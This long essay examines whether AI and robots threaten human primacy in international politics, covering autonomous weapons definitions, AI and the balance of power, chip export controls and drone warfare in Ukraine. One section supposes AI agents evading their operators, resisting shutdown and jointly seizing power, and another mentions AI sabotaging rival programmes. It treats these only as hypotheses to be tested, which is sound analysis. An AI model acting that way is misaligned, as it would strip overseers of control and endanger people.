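# Do robots threaten human primacy in international politics?

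## What would it mean for machines to displace humans in international politics?

Human primacy in international politics means that people, through states and other bodies, make the decisions that determine war, peace and the distribution of power. Until recently, nothing else could have made those decisions. Armed forces and governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) and robots to find targets, fly aircraft, read intelligence and compare courses of action. Scholars, officers and technologists disagree about where this leads.

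The alarmed view is that human primacy may not last, because machines sift more data and react faster than any human staff. States that keep people in every decision may therefore lose to states that do not. Control could pass to machines gradually or, in the worst case, against human resistance. Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie are among the writers who think AI could remake the order of states.

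Sceptics reply that machines change how people fight but that people still decide whether to fight, since someone has to determine what a war is for. They also doubt that war drives technical progress as it once did, and they regard the machine uprising as an idea borrowed from fiction.

### States and the people who act for them

No government stands above the governments of the world, so a state under attack has no police to call, only allies, if it has any and if they come. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, a term that here does not imply chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* explains it as the lack of a common authority to make and enforce rules. Realists, the school that stresses power and conflict, conclude that each state has to see to its own survival. Liberals put more weight on shared norms and cooperation,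 though they do not claim that a world government exists. The classic illustration is Melos, a small island that Athens ordered to surrender in 416 BC. The Melians appealed to justice, to the gods and to their Spartan relatives, but none of these saved them.

Anarchy gives every state a reason to adopt autonomous weapons, because a rival might adopt them first, and it leaves nobody able to order all states to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, senior American defence officials have publicly said that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

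"The United States", however, is shorthand. Hudson (2005), in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, argued that states are abstractions and cannot act, and that everything that happens between nations rests on human beings deciding alone or in groups. The people who handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, were not interchangeable with one another or equivalent to their states, and different people in the same position might have acted differently. Tang and Pang (2025), in *人工智能与国际关系学* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Study of International Relations"), extend this point to lower ranks. In their reading of the declassified record, the world escaped catastrophe in 1962 thanks both to deliberation in the White House and the Kremlin and to individuals at sea and in the air who followed their own judgment at the critical moment.

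People can also refuse orders. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, would not carry out the martial law order against the protests in Beijing. A military court tried him the next year. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives the transcript, and Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990 and gives the charge as disobeying that order. The crackdown went ahead without Xu, but the leadership needed other officers who would obey. A government that orders a war depends on its officers in the same way as one that orders a domestic crackdown. Software that does a soldier's job removes a point at which someone could refuse. That would shift power from the ranks to their leaders, and the leaders need not give up any decisions to the software.

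Machines could displace humans in international politics without being agents themselves, if people stopped making decisions and accepted whatever the software presented. Hudson held that only human beings can be agents, and Tang and Pang also hold that AI imitates human intelligence and care but has no free will or inner experience. Even if they are right, it seems premature to conclude that machines cannot displace humans before looking at the evidence.

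### Robots, AI and autonomous weapons

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, whether a person or software controls it. Cummings, Roff and colleagues (2018) give a workable definition of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House. They define it as a computer system's ability to do things that ordinarily require human intelligence, such as seeing, recognising speech and making decisions. They admitted that this definition is loose, since a household thermostat arguably meets it.

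Many AI systems have no body. A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions, plan and, when it has tools, act. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Either may affect a war more from inside a headquarters than a walking robot would at the front.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that a pilot steers by radio from another continent is a robot but not an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American definition depends on what the operator does, not on how advanced the technology is. Engineers may define autonomy differently. For Cummings and colleagues, an automated system follows fixed if-then rules and gives the same output for the same input, while an autonomous one reasons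 with probabilities and may behave differently on two identical occasions. A weapon with simple fixed rules can therefore be autonomous under the American definition but only automated under the engineering one. The American definition is the useful one for examining whether a person or a machine decides.

States have not agreed on a binding definition of an autonomous weapon. Government experts working under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, drafted one in their *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025). It describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance. By August 2026 the group's draft report contained a characterisation that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called workable and urged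 states to preserve. Turkey joined the consensus in a United Nations session but said the characterisation left future understandings open. In November a review conference of the treaty failed to open negotiations on legal rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and that states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

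A decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve. According to the ICRC, such software can feed a weapon system without making it an autonomous weapon, as long as a person makes the decision. The technical difference is small, because a program that recommends targets to an officer becomes part of an autonomous weapon if its output is connected directly to a launcher. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, narrows the difference further.

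### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe the operator's role by position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and striking it.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a "fire and forget" missile. The operator picks a target and launches the missile, which then guides itself only to that target.

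With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets on its own while a person watches and can only stop it. Defence against incoming missiles is the typical case, because a large salvo leaves no time to approve each shot. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons allowed such systems for the local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, but did not allow them to select humans as targets.

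When humans are out of the loop, nobody approves the particular strike or stands ready to halt it. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. People choose the area and when to launch the drone. Such weapons appeal to armies that expect jamming to cut the radio link between operator and drone.

*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American policy does not require a human in the loop and never uses the phrase. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is compatible with no human control at the moment of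 attack. Many people nonetheless believe that the policy requires a human in the loop. Even General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army Futures Command, spoke in 2021 as though a human had to take part in any lethal decision.

Whether there is a human in the loop depends on who approves individual strikes, which is a separate question from who decides to go to war. A president could order a campaign with weapons that nobody supervises in flight and still be fully in charge of it, while an officer could approve every strike without having any say in the decision to fight.

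### Three claims about displacement

People who say that machines threaten human primacy may mean any of the following.

1. Machines, as tools, shift power among states.
2. People remain formally in charge but no longer decide.
3. Machines act as independent powers against people.

Machines shift power among states when a state that has them gets its way over a state that lacks them, in battle, in deterrence or at the negotiating table. Evidence of this would be states gaining or losing power according to whether they have the machines, in ways that money, numbers, geography and allies do not explain. Such a shift could ruin a country, but it would not end human primacy, because power would only pass from some people to others.

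The claim that people no longer decide is hard to test, because an officer who approves nearly everything a program proposes may have stopped thinking or may have a very good program. Investigators can learn more from cases where the program is wrong. They can plant errors in an exercise, or review real ones, and ask whether the people in charge caught them, had time to catch them, and could have refused without wrecking their careers. If people approve bad proposals as readily as good ones, their approval adds nothing and the machine has in effect chosen. Among national leaders, the equivalent would be a government with no reason for a policy beyond the software's recommendation, or a crisis in which automated systems drove escalation (a rise in the scale or violence of a conflict, up to the use of nuclear weapons) before leaders could meet. Evidence that people regularly reject or rewrite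 proposals, and that outcomes differ when they do, would count against the claim.

For machines to act as independent powers, AI systems would have to pursue aims that no person gave them, persist when people tried to stop them, and control enough money, computing power or force to matter to a state. The extreme case is an uprising in which AI systems act together to take power from people against their will. A missile strike on a hospital caused by software misreading an image is an error, and a government that sends a drone against its own citizens is using a tool, so neither is evidence of independent machines. An AI agent that evades its operators during a test is some evidence, because it may show aims and persistence, though it does not show power on the scale of states. Systems that reliably stop on command, and that cannot run for long without human maintenance and electricity, would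 be evidence against independence.

The three claims need different evidence, so proving one does not prove another. A drone force that wins a campaign shows that machines bring power, but not whether its commanders were still making the decisions or whether its software had purposes of its own. If an army lost because its officers trusted a bad program, people would have stopped deciding, but the state with the machines would have lost power. AI agents could turn on their operators in a country at peace without changing any borders. The claims are connected in one way, because people who delegate more also give software more access to weapons, networks and money, which would make independent action easier if a system ever attempted it. This is a reason to worry about delegation, but it is not evidence that a system will act independently.

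### An early case for scepticism

In 2018, Cummings and colleagues made one of the earlier careful arguments that humans would stay in charge of international politics. They defined politics as the mechanism by which people weigh competing objectives, a task that is complex within a state and more complex between states, and wrote that it may be among the hardest human activities to automate. They added that human-level general AI would probably take decades, or perhaps centuries, to develop. Even if it came sooner, they expected people to resist handing responsibility to machines, as disputes over driverless cars and robotic weapons already suggested. They thought it safe to assume that AI would not replace humans at the top level of decision-making, though it would change what those humans knew and how fast they had to act.

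They expected AI to take on three kinds of work. Analytical systems would do tedious jobs such as watching the sensors that verify an arms control treaty. Predictive systems might forecast an opponent's position in a negotiation and, if they became accurate and trusted, open a power gap between states that had them and states that did not. Operational systems, meaning robots in the ordinary sense, would come last. They doubted that autonomy in itself changed the balance of power, because an autonomous strike aircraft has more endurance and is more expendable than a piloted one but is less flexible. They thought autonomous cyberweapons might be an exception. They also saw AI expertise moving from military to commercial employers, which favours the movement of technology from civilian to military use (spin-on) over the reverse (spin-off).

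The question rests on a distinction between prediction and judgment. Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, such as the probability that a building is a military site. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, and therefore what to do with a prediction. The chapter on warfare makes a related distinction, ranking tasks by uncertainty from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise. Computers are strongest at tasks based on skills and rules, such as flying an aircraft, while humans keep the advantage where uncertainty is high.

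The report appeared in June 2018, before language models could hold a conversation or carry out a task, so its picture of the technology is dated and its timetable for human-level AI deserves little weight now. It illustrated the limits of machines with a computer that fails to recognise a cat when something hides the cat's face, and called it premature to describe swarms of small robots as ready for deployment. On 2 December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the American military was setting dates for a command of that name, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed it.

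The argument about weighing objectives holds up better, because it never depended wholly on what machines could do. A language model can write a fluent comparison of a ceasefire and an offensive, but greater skill does not settle whose losses count for how much, or who has the authority to decide that. The expectation that people will resist handing over responsibility is weaker, since it describes attitudes in 2018, and attitudes change under pressure from rivals.

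Even at its strongest, though, the argument is mostly about who holds the top posts. It is less reassuring about people who keep their posts but stop making the decisions, a problem Cummings and colleagues recognized. They cited the Tesla that drove at full speed into the side of a truck in May 2016, killing its driver, after sunlight on the white trailer confused its sensors. The car neither braked nor gave a warning. Investigators held the driver ultimately responsible for failing to oversee a system that was doing the driving. Cummings and colleagues warned that a similar gap in responsibility could open wherever officials and machines work as a team, with larger consequences the more such teams have to decide.

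## Will AI change which states hold power?

States have risen and fallen with new machines. AI could shift power among them in the same way if it affects how powerful a state is and some states have much more AI than others.

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told students at the start of the Russian school year that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, took the remark from RT, a Russian state-funded outlet. AIwire's *Putin* (2017) also reported his less-quoted remark that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly.

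Nine years later, the Russian analyst Timofei Bordachev took nearly the opposite position in *¿Para qué necesita la humanidad la IA?* ("What Does Humanity Need AI For?"), an essay published by RT en Español in 2026. He holds that politics always prevails over technology, so weaker countries need not fall under the control of whoever owns the data centres. Bode, in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, finds the same division in scholarship on the balance of power. Determinists treat technology as a force with its own logic, to which states can only adapt, while instrumentalists treat it as a neutral tool that states use for their own ends.

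### A military lead

Kissinger, a former American secretary of state, and Schmidt and Mundie, both former technology executives, illustrate the military argument with the fall of Constantinople in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In 1452 a Hungarian engineer offered Emperor Constantine XI a giant cannon. The emperor had neither the means nor the foresight to accept, so the engineer built a more mobile version for Sultan Mehmed II, whose army needed only 55 days to breach walls that had protected the city for a thousand years. The three expect AI to bring another such jump in speed and mobility, with software coordinating whole fleets of drones. If some states adopted AI at the highest level well before others, the rest could struggle even to survive. Milley and Schmidt (2024), in *America Isn’t Ready for the Wars of the Future*, see this beginning in Ukraine,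 where drones and their operators use AI to avoid obstacles and identify possible targets.

A state could also gain a lead through better analysis. *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari's introduction to a forum of scholars on AI and international relations, cites a 2017 scenario by Allen and Chan. In it, a state's AI-based analysis becomes so good that the state gains a decisive advantage in decision-making and turns to a more aggressive foreign policy.

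Fear of such a lead can do damage even if nobody ever obtains one. In 1978 Robert Jervis, whom Bode quotes, described the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie apply this to superintelligent AI, a hypothetical AI more intelligent than a human. Whoever got it first might want to stop anyone else from getting it, and would assume that rivals were thinking the same way. The system itself might sabotage rivals' programmes, much as the computer worm Stuxnet is thought to have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges.

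Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on similar reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if a state seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. The rivals would therefore try to disable the project by hacking it or, if that failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Every government can foresee this, so none should bid for a monopoly. The three call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

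Deterrence of this kind works only if rivals notice a project in time. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect companies and countries to stop publishing their research and perhaps to publish false results. They recall that in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on fission had suddenly stopped, and inferred that the United States was building an atomic bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence of a secret project today, because AI companies also have commercial reasons not to publish.

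The three also doubt that anyone can measure a lead properly. AI is part of many technologies, and a state may be ahead in one and behind in another. Even if one side were known to be a certain number of months ahead, a sudden breakthrough could reverse the order.

### How long leads last

The best available figures compare closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight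 model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The leading closed model is American and the leading open-weight model is Chinese, so three months is also a rough estimate of the American lead over China in models the public can use. Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure deserves some weight because developers can tune a model to public test questions.

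Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. So the real lead is probably longer than three months, though outsiders cannot tell by how much. This matters for military power because a government could use a model that its companies have not released.

Even a lead of several years in AI would not necessarily let a state dictate to other states. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union still consolidated its hold on Eastern Europe. The bomb was much easier to keep from others than an AI model that anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. No government can now take that ability away from everyone who has the model.

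### Invention and adoption

AI could also change which states hold power by making one state's economy grow faster than others for long enough. This economic route is slower but may matter more, because a richer state can buy more of everything, including weapons. If two equal economies grew at 2 and 3 percent a year, the faster one would be about 22 percent larger after twenty years.

The state that invents a technology may not get that growth. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the great economic shifts of the past favoured the states that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies, wherever it was invented. Germany led the new chemical industry of the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power because it trained many mechanical engineers and spread machine-based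 manufacturing across many industries. In the 1980s Japan was very good at making semiconductors and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers more widely and kept its lead. If the same holds for AI, the state of a country's engineering schools and ordinary firms would predict its power better than the ranking of its best AI models.

The fall of Constantinople fits Ding's argument rather well. The Byzantine emperor and the Ottoman sultan could both have had the same cannon, but the sultan paid for it and took the city.

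Other scholars reach similar conclusions about armies. Baele and Bukhari cite Michael Horowitz, who argues that AI is spreading so fast in civilian industry that being first brings less advantage than it did with nuclear technology. In the same forum, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen expect institutions and social habits to shape AI's effect on military power more than the technology does. Even with a better model, an army still has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and decide whom to trust with the results.

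A hypothetical example shows how the length of a lead and the speed of adoption together determine the gap between two armies. Suppose armies A and B are the same size, and A obtains a useful AI system L months before B obtains an equally good one. Each army needs T months to equip and retrain all its units at an even pace. If L is no longer than T, A has equipped a share L/T of its force when B begins. The gap stays at that size until A finishes, and then B catches up.

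| A's lead (L) | Time to equip a whole army (T) | A's largest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 months | 125 units |
| 12 months | 24 months | 500 units |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1,000 units |

If state A starts adopting a technology three months before state B, and each army takes two years to finish, A is never ahead by more than an eighth of its force. If both armies could finish in three months, A's whole force would have the technology by the time B started.

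A state that starts later can still overtake the leader if it equips its army faster. If A needs 36 months to equip its army and B needs only 18, B catches up in month 6, three months after it started. By month 21 B has equipped its whole army, while A has equipped 583 units. A government in A's position would gain more from reforming its procurement than from developing the technology another month earlier.

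But adoption does not always take years. A small team with access to a data centre could use a new model for cyberattacks within days, so even a short lead could matter a great deal there. The calculation also covers only one system, but A would soon have a better one. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, describes open models as perpetually catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If AI also speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage could grow instead of staying at a few months. None of the technologies in Ding's historical cases improved itself, so on this point Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have the stronger argument, provided that such growth is possible and rivals cannot interrupt it.

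### Chips, data centres and dependence

A state may gain power over others by owning what they need. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* draws on the British scholar Susan Strange, who distinguished the power to make another state do something from structural power, the power to set the framework in which others must act. Strange found structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge. A country that controls the supply of AI chips has some structural power, because it can set conditions on what others build without threatening them.

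The United States is in the strongest position. According to ORF Middle East, a policy institute, it has by far the largest share of the world's data-centre capacity. Its data centres used around 31 gigawatts of electricity in 2025, and the institute expects that figure to roughly double by 2027. The largest cloud companies spent about $256 billion in 2024 and may spend $600 to $750 billion in 2026. But American firms do not control the whole supply chain. Baele and Bukhari note that factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. Controlling a vital part of the chain is not enough to make a state a great power, since Taiwan still depends heavily on American support against China.

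Open-weight models reduce this dependence in one respect. The owner of a closed model can cut off a government's access to it, but a government that has downloaded Kimi can keep running it whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government decides, as long as it has the chips to do so.

Bordachev's own example of the Gulf monarchies is the best test of his argument. He writes that they choose American AI infrastructure because they see it as a new kind of American military base, which might protect them from attack by Iran or Israel. Similarly, a government in the former Soviet Union first decides whether to move closer to the West or to China and then lets the corresponding companies build data centres. In both cases the dependence results from an earlier political choice.

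Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, gives the Gulf states a different motive, arguing that they are investing in AI because the money and influence they get from oil are already shrinking. This also supports Bordachev's broader point, since investing to secure future income is a political choice. The monarchies have not relied on a single supplier either. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have been building data centres and running telecom networks there for nearly a decade.

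Once a government chooses an AI supplier, it is less free to work with others. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that G42 gained access to advanced Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models, but first had to give up its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms. The United Arab Emirates has since hedged by backing the French AI company Mistral and committing at least $35 billion to data centres in France. According to the Atlantic Council, their money gives Gulf states room to negotiate, but the chips and the most capable models still come from two jurisdictions.

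Bordachev's examples also involve governments that several suppliers are courting. A poor country without competing offers has to choose between dependence and going without the technology. The essay's English version describes American attempts to preserve geopolitical dominance through technological leadership. If such attempts work even in part, technology gives the politicians who control it more to bargain with. Bordachev seems to accept this in the foreword to a report he wrote with Sytnik and colleagues for the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign policy forum. He writes there that AI is shaping the power capabilities of states.

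Bordachev is right that a data centre can't make a country dependent until a government lets it in. He is less convincing about what happens next, because the supplier can then make it harder for the country to leave the arrangement. In either case, the owner of the chips gains power, and people decide how to use that power.

Governments also depend on companies, sometimes foreign ones. BISI's *Private algorithms and public force* warns that Gulf governments may come to rely on outside firms for parts of their intelligence analysis and operational planning, because those firms control the models, the training data and the computers that keep both up to date.

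### What export controls have achieved

If chips are a source of power, withholding them should weaken a rival. In 2022, the United States imposed export controls on advanced chips bound for China. President Biden's administration later drew up a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which included detailed controls on exports to other countries too. President Trump rescinded it in May 2025, on the day he landed in Riyadh. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes his approach there as more transactional and aimed at securing American firms' dominance in key markets.

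Chinese models remain close to the best ones despite the controls. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on one index at its launch in October, when the best closed model scored 58 and cost twice as much to use. Buyers outside China and the United States may care more about the lower price than the three-point gap.

American companies and agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they are right, China's progress depends on access to American models, and the case for controls partly survives because the United States could slow that progress by restricting access. 佘 (2026) disputes this in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After Two Quiet Months, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face for Chinese Models?"). American firms had already tightened their defences against distillation when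 K3.1 Pro appeared, and Moonshot attributes the gains of the preceding model, K3, to original changes in its architecture. But Moonshot has an obvious interest in that account, and one release does not settle the matter.

The controls may still hurt China in ways that rankings of the best models do not measure. 佘 concedes that Chinese laboratories are at a disadvantage in computing power and money, and notes that from late July until K3.1 Pro they released only smaller, faster models. A country can train one excellent model with limited computing power and still lack the chips to run it for millions of workers and soldiers. If Ding's argument is right, that shortage would be the more serious handicap. Nobody can observe how far China would have come without the controls, so a small gap does not prove that the controls failed.

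American restrictions have also had drawbacks. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* (Pomozova and Litvak, 2025) reports that China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and that American sanctions have pushed states to develop their own technology. In the Gulf, according to War on the Rocks, a Biden-era executive order on AI strengthened American safeguards but helped Huawei, because customers who feared delays looked for other suppliers. The clearest American success there is G42's break with Chinese suppliers, which came from a conditional offer of chips.

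### Powers that are not states

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie also consider a larger change than a new ranking of states. They write that countries can keep some stability as long as the major actors are human, even if AI advises them. If AI systems became practically independent political, diplomatic and military entities, the balance of power would give way to a disequilibrium that nobody has experienced. The balance has lasted partly because its members were roughly alike. Machines have no concept of triumph or honour, at least for now. They might settle disputes by dividing territory according to complex calculations, or value an outcome so far above individual lives that they drift into wars of attrition.

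The essay gives no mechanism by which AI would become independent of its owners, so this part is a scenario and not a forecast.

Their other scenarios keep people in charge but weaken governments. Companies that own AI could form alliances and take over some functions of states, or freely available models could let small groups provide for and defend themselves. The first would be an extreme form of the dependence that Gulf governments already have on their suppliers. But so far the US government has been able to control where American companies sell their chips, which suggests that the state is still more powerful than they are.

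### Which states have gained so far

Baele and Bukhari argue that AI's effects on international relations are real but mostly reinforce what is already there. The states that already dominate the international system and the world economy are the most likely to benefit from military AI, while smaller states come under pressure to align with the United States or China.

Russia's own position counts against Putin's remark. Pomozova and Litvak cite a 2023 index that ranked it 19th in AI infrastructure and 39th in research, behind Greece and Qatar. Yet Russia has fought the largest war in Europe since 1945, and other governments still have to reckon with it because it has nuclear weapons, a large army and oil. If leadership in AI decided rank among states, Russia ought to have become a minor power. Such indices may miss secret military work, which Pomozova and Litvak think is better than the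 rankings suggest, but that is hardly enough to explain the gap between Russia's AI rankings and its power.

The United Arab Emirates has gained some influence through AI, though it paid for this with oil money and still needs American permission for the chips. China was a rival to the United States well before it had good language models. Money, numbers, geography and allies explain whatever power these countries have gained or lost. AI has so far widened the gap between the two leading states and those that buy from them, but it has not clearly changed the order of any two major powers. That could change if a lead in AI began to grow on its own or if one large state adopted AI much faster than its rivals.

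## How much of the fighting do machines now do?

Robots do far more of the killing in Ukraine than in any earlier war. By Ukraine's count, drones caused about 70 percent of Russian casualties in September 2026. But people still steer most of these drones and choose nearly all their targets.

The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives. The operator watches live video from its camera and usually steers it into the target.

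### Drones and ground robots in numbers

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Serhiy Boev, a deputy defence minister, told a NATO conference that Ukraine planned to make 7 million in 2026. Wall's *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026) reported a similar target from the Defence Ministry in April.

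Higher figures tend to describe what factories could make. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year. President Volodymyr Zelensky's figure for all drones is 10 million, with plans for 20 million, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. Independent analysts expect 5 or 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*. That estimate fits Ukraine's rate of use. Euromaidan Press reported that Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones in June and that Ukraine was launching 50 percent more. At that rate, Ukraine would launch about 5.4 million in a year.

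The figures for Russian production come from Ukraine and contradict each other. TechRadar, citing Ukrainian intelligence, puts output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. Ukraine's General Staff, in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones* (2026), put the Russian plan for 2026 at more than 7 million FPV drones, 3 million more than in 2025. The lower estimate is hard to believe, because at June's rate Russia would use up 1.8 million drones in six months.

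Ukraine's Defence Ministry, the main source for casualties, estimates that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and 25 October 2026. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives monthly figures that range from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. Rushton's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) compares September's 32,739 drone casualties with the General Staff's total of 46,230 Russian losses that month. By these figures, drones caused about 70 percent of Russian losses in September.

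Other official and press figures differ. In January the security council attributed 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones alone, while Euromaidan Press puts the share at up to 90 percent. The 90 percent figure does not fit the ministry's count of 27,072 drone casualties in June, which is 69 percent of the total Russian losses of about 39,300 that the same article gives for that month.

All these numbers come from Ukraine. The ministry requires video of each strike, which Brave1, a defence innovation body, verifies. But verified strikes earn units points to spend on equipment, so units have a reason to claim doubtful ones. Drones film their own attacks, while mines leave no video, so the drones' share is probably easier to overstate than to understate. Rushton writes that drones cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides, but Ukraine publishes no comparable monthly count of its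 own losses.

More drones have not caused many more casualties. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, counted 33,019 Russian soldiers struck in December 2025, about the same as the ministry's figure for the following September. According to Kyiv Post's *Syrsky*, Brovdi's crews flew more than 339,000 missions that December, about ten per casualty. Many of these were presumably reconnaissance flights. Russian troops may also have adapted and become harder to hit.

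Ground robots mostly carry supplies. They completed 31,398 missions for Ukraine in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry data reported in Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Russian FPV drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots take supplies forward and bring the wounded back. Some also lay mines, clear them or attack. Ukraine's army received nearly 15,000 ground robots in 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*.

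One large attack by armed ground robots seems to have failed. In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels described an assault by 28 Ukrainian robots near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight with explosives to detonate at Russian positions. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) reports that no soldiers went with them and that Russian drones won the engagement. The details come from the Russian side, which had an interest in reporting a victory.

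Even official counts of robots can be unreliable. Ukraine claimed in November to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 alone. But Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, noted that the General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213. The gap may partly reflect robots that survived a hit, but neither number is precise enough to rely on heavily.

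### Who performs each part of a strike

A drone strike consists of several functions, and software has taken over some of them much more than others.

| Function | What it involves | Who usually performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Flying to the target area | A person, with software helping or taking over on some drones |
| Search | Looking for possible targets | A person watching video, sometimes with software that marks objects |
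| Target selection | Choosing which object to attack | A person |
| Final approach | Flying the last stretch to the target | Software on drones that have it, a person on the rest |
| Decision to fire | Committing the drone to the attack | A person |

Engineers can add AI to an ordinary FPV drone by attaching a module, which may be just a camera and a chip. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* identifies navigation and the last stretch of the attack as the AI's two main uses. To navigate, the software can compare the camera's images with stored images of the ground, or calculate the drone's position from its movements. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) describes Ukrainian systems that use each method to navigate without GPS.

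In the search for targets, software mostly helps people get through more video. It can mark a shape as a probable vehicle or soldier, but an operator then decides whether to attack. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar gave one reason for keeping a person in charge. Software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the Ukrainians who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Bondar described their reluctance as a matter of safety more than ethics, which suggests that it could fade if the software became more accurate.

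The operator of an FPV drone decides to fire when they confirm the target and let the software take over. They can still call off the attack while the radio link works. If the link fails, the drone resembles a "fire and forget" missile, because a person chose the target but can no longer call the weapon back.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, so a drone it calls autonomous may be one that a person steers throughout its flight. The Snake Island Institute concluded in August 2025 that human operators still controlled most Russian and Ukrainian systems, despite Russian claims of full autonomy. A year later both armies were testing more autonomy, but at scale they still used machine vision only for the final approach to a target.

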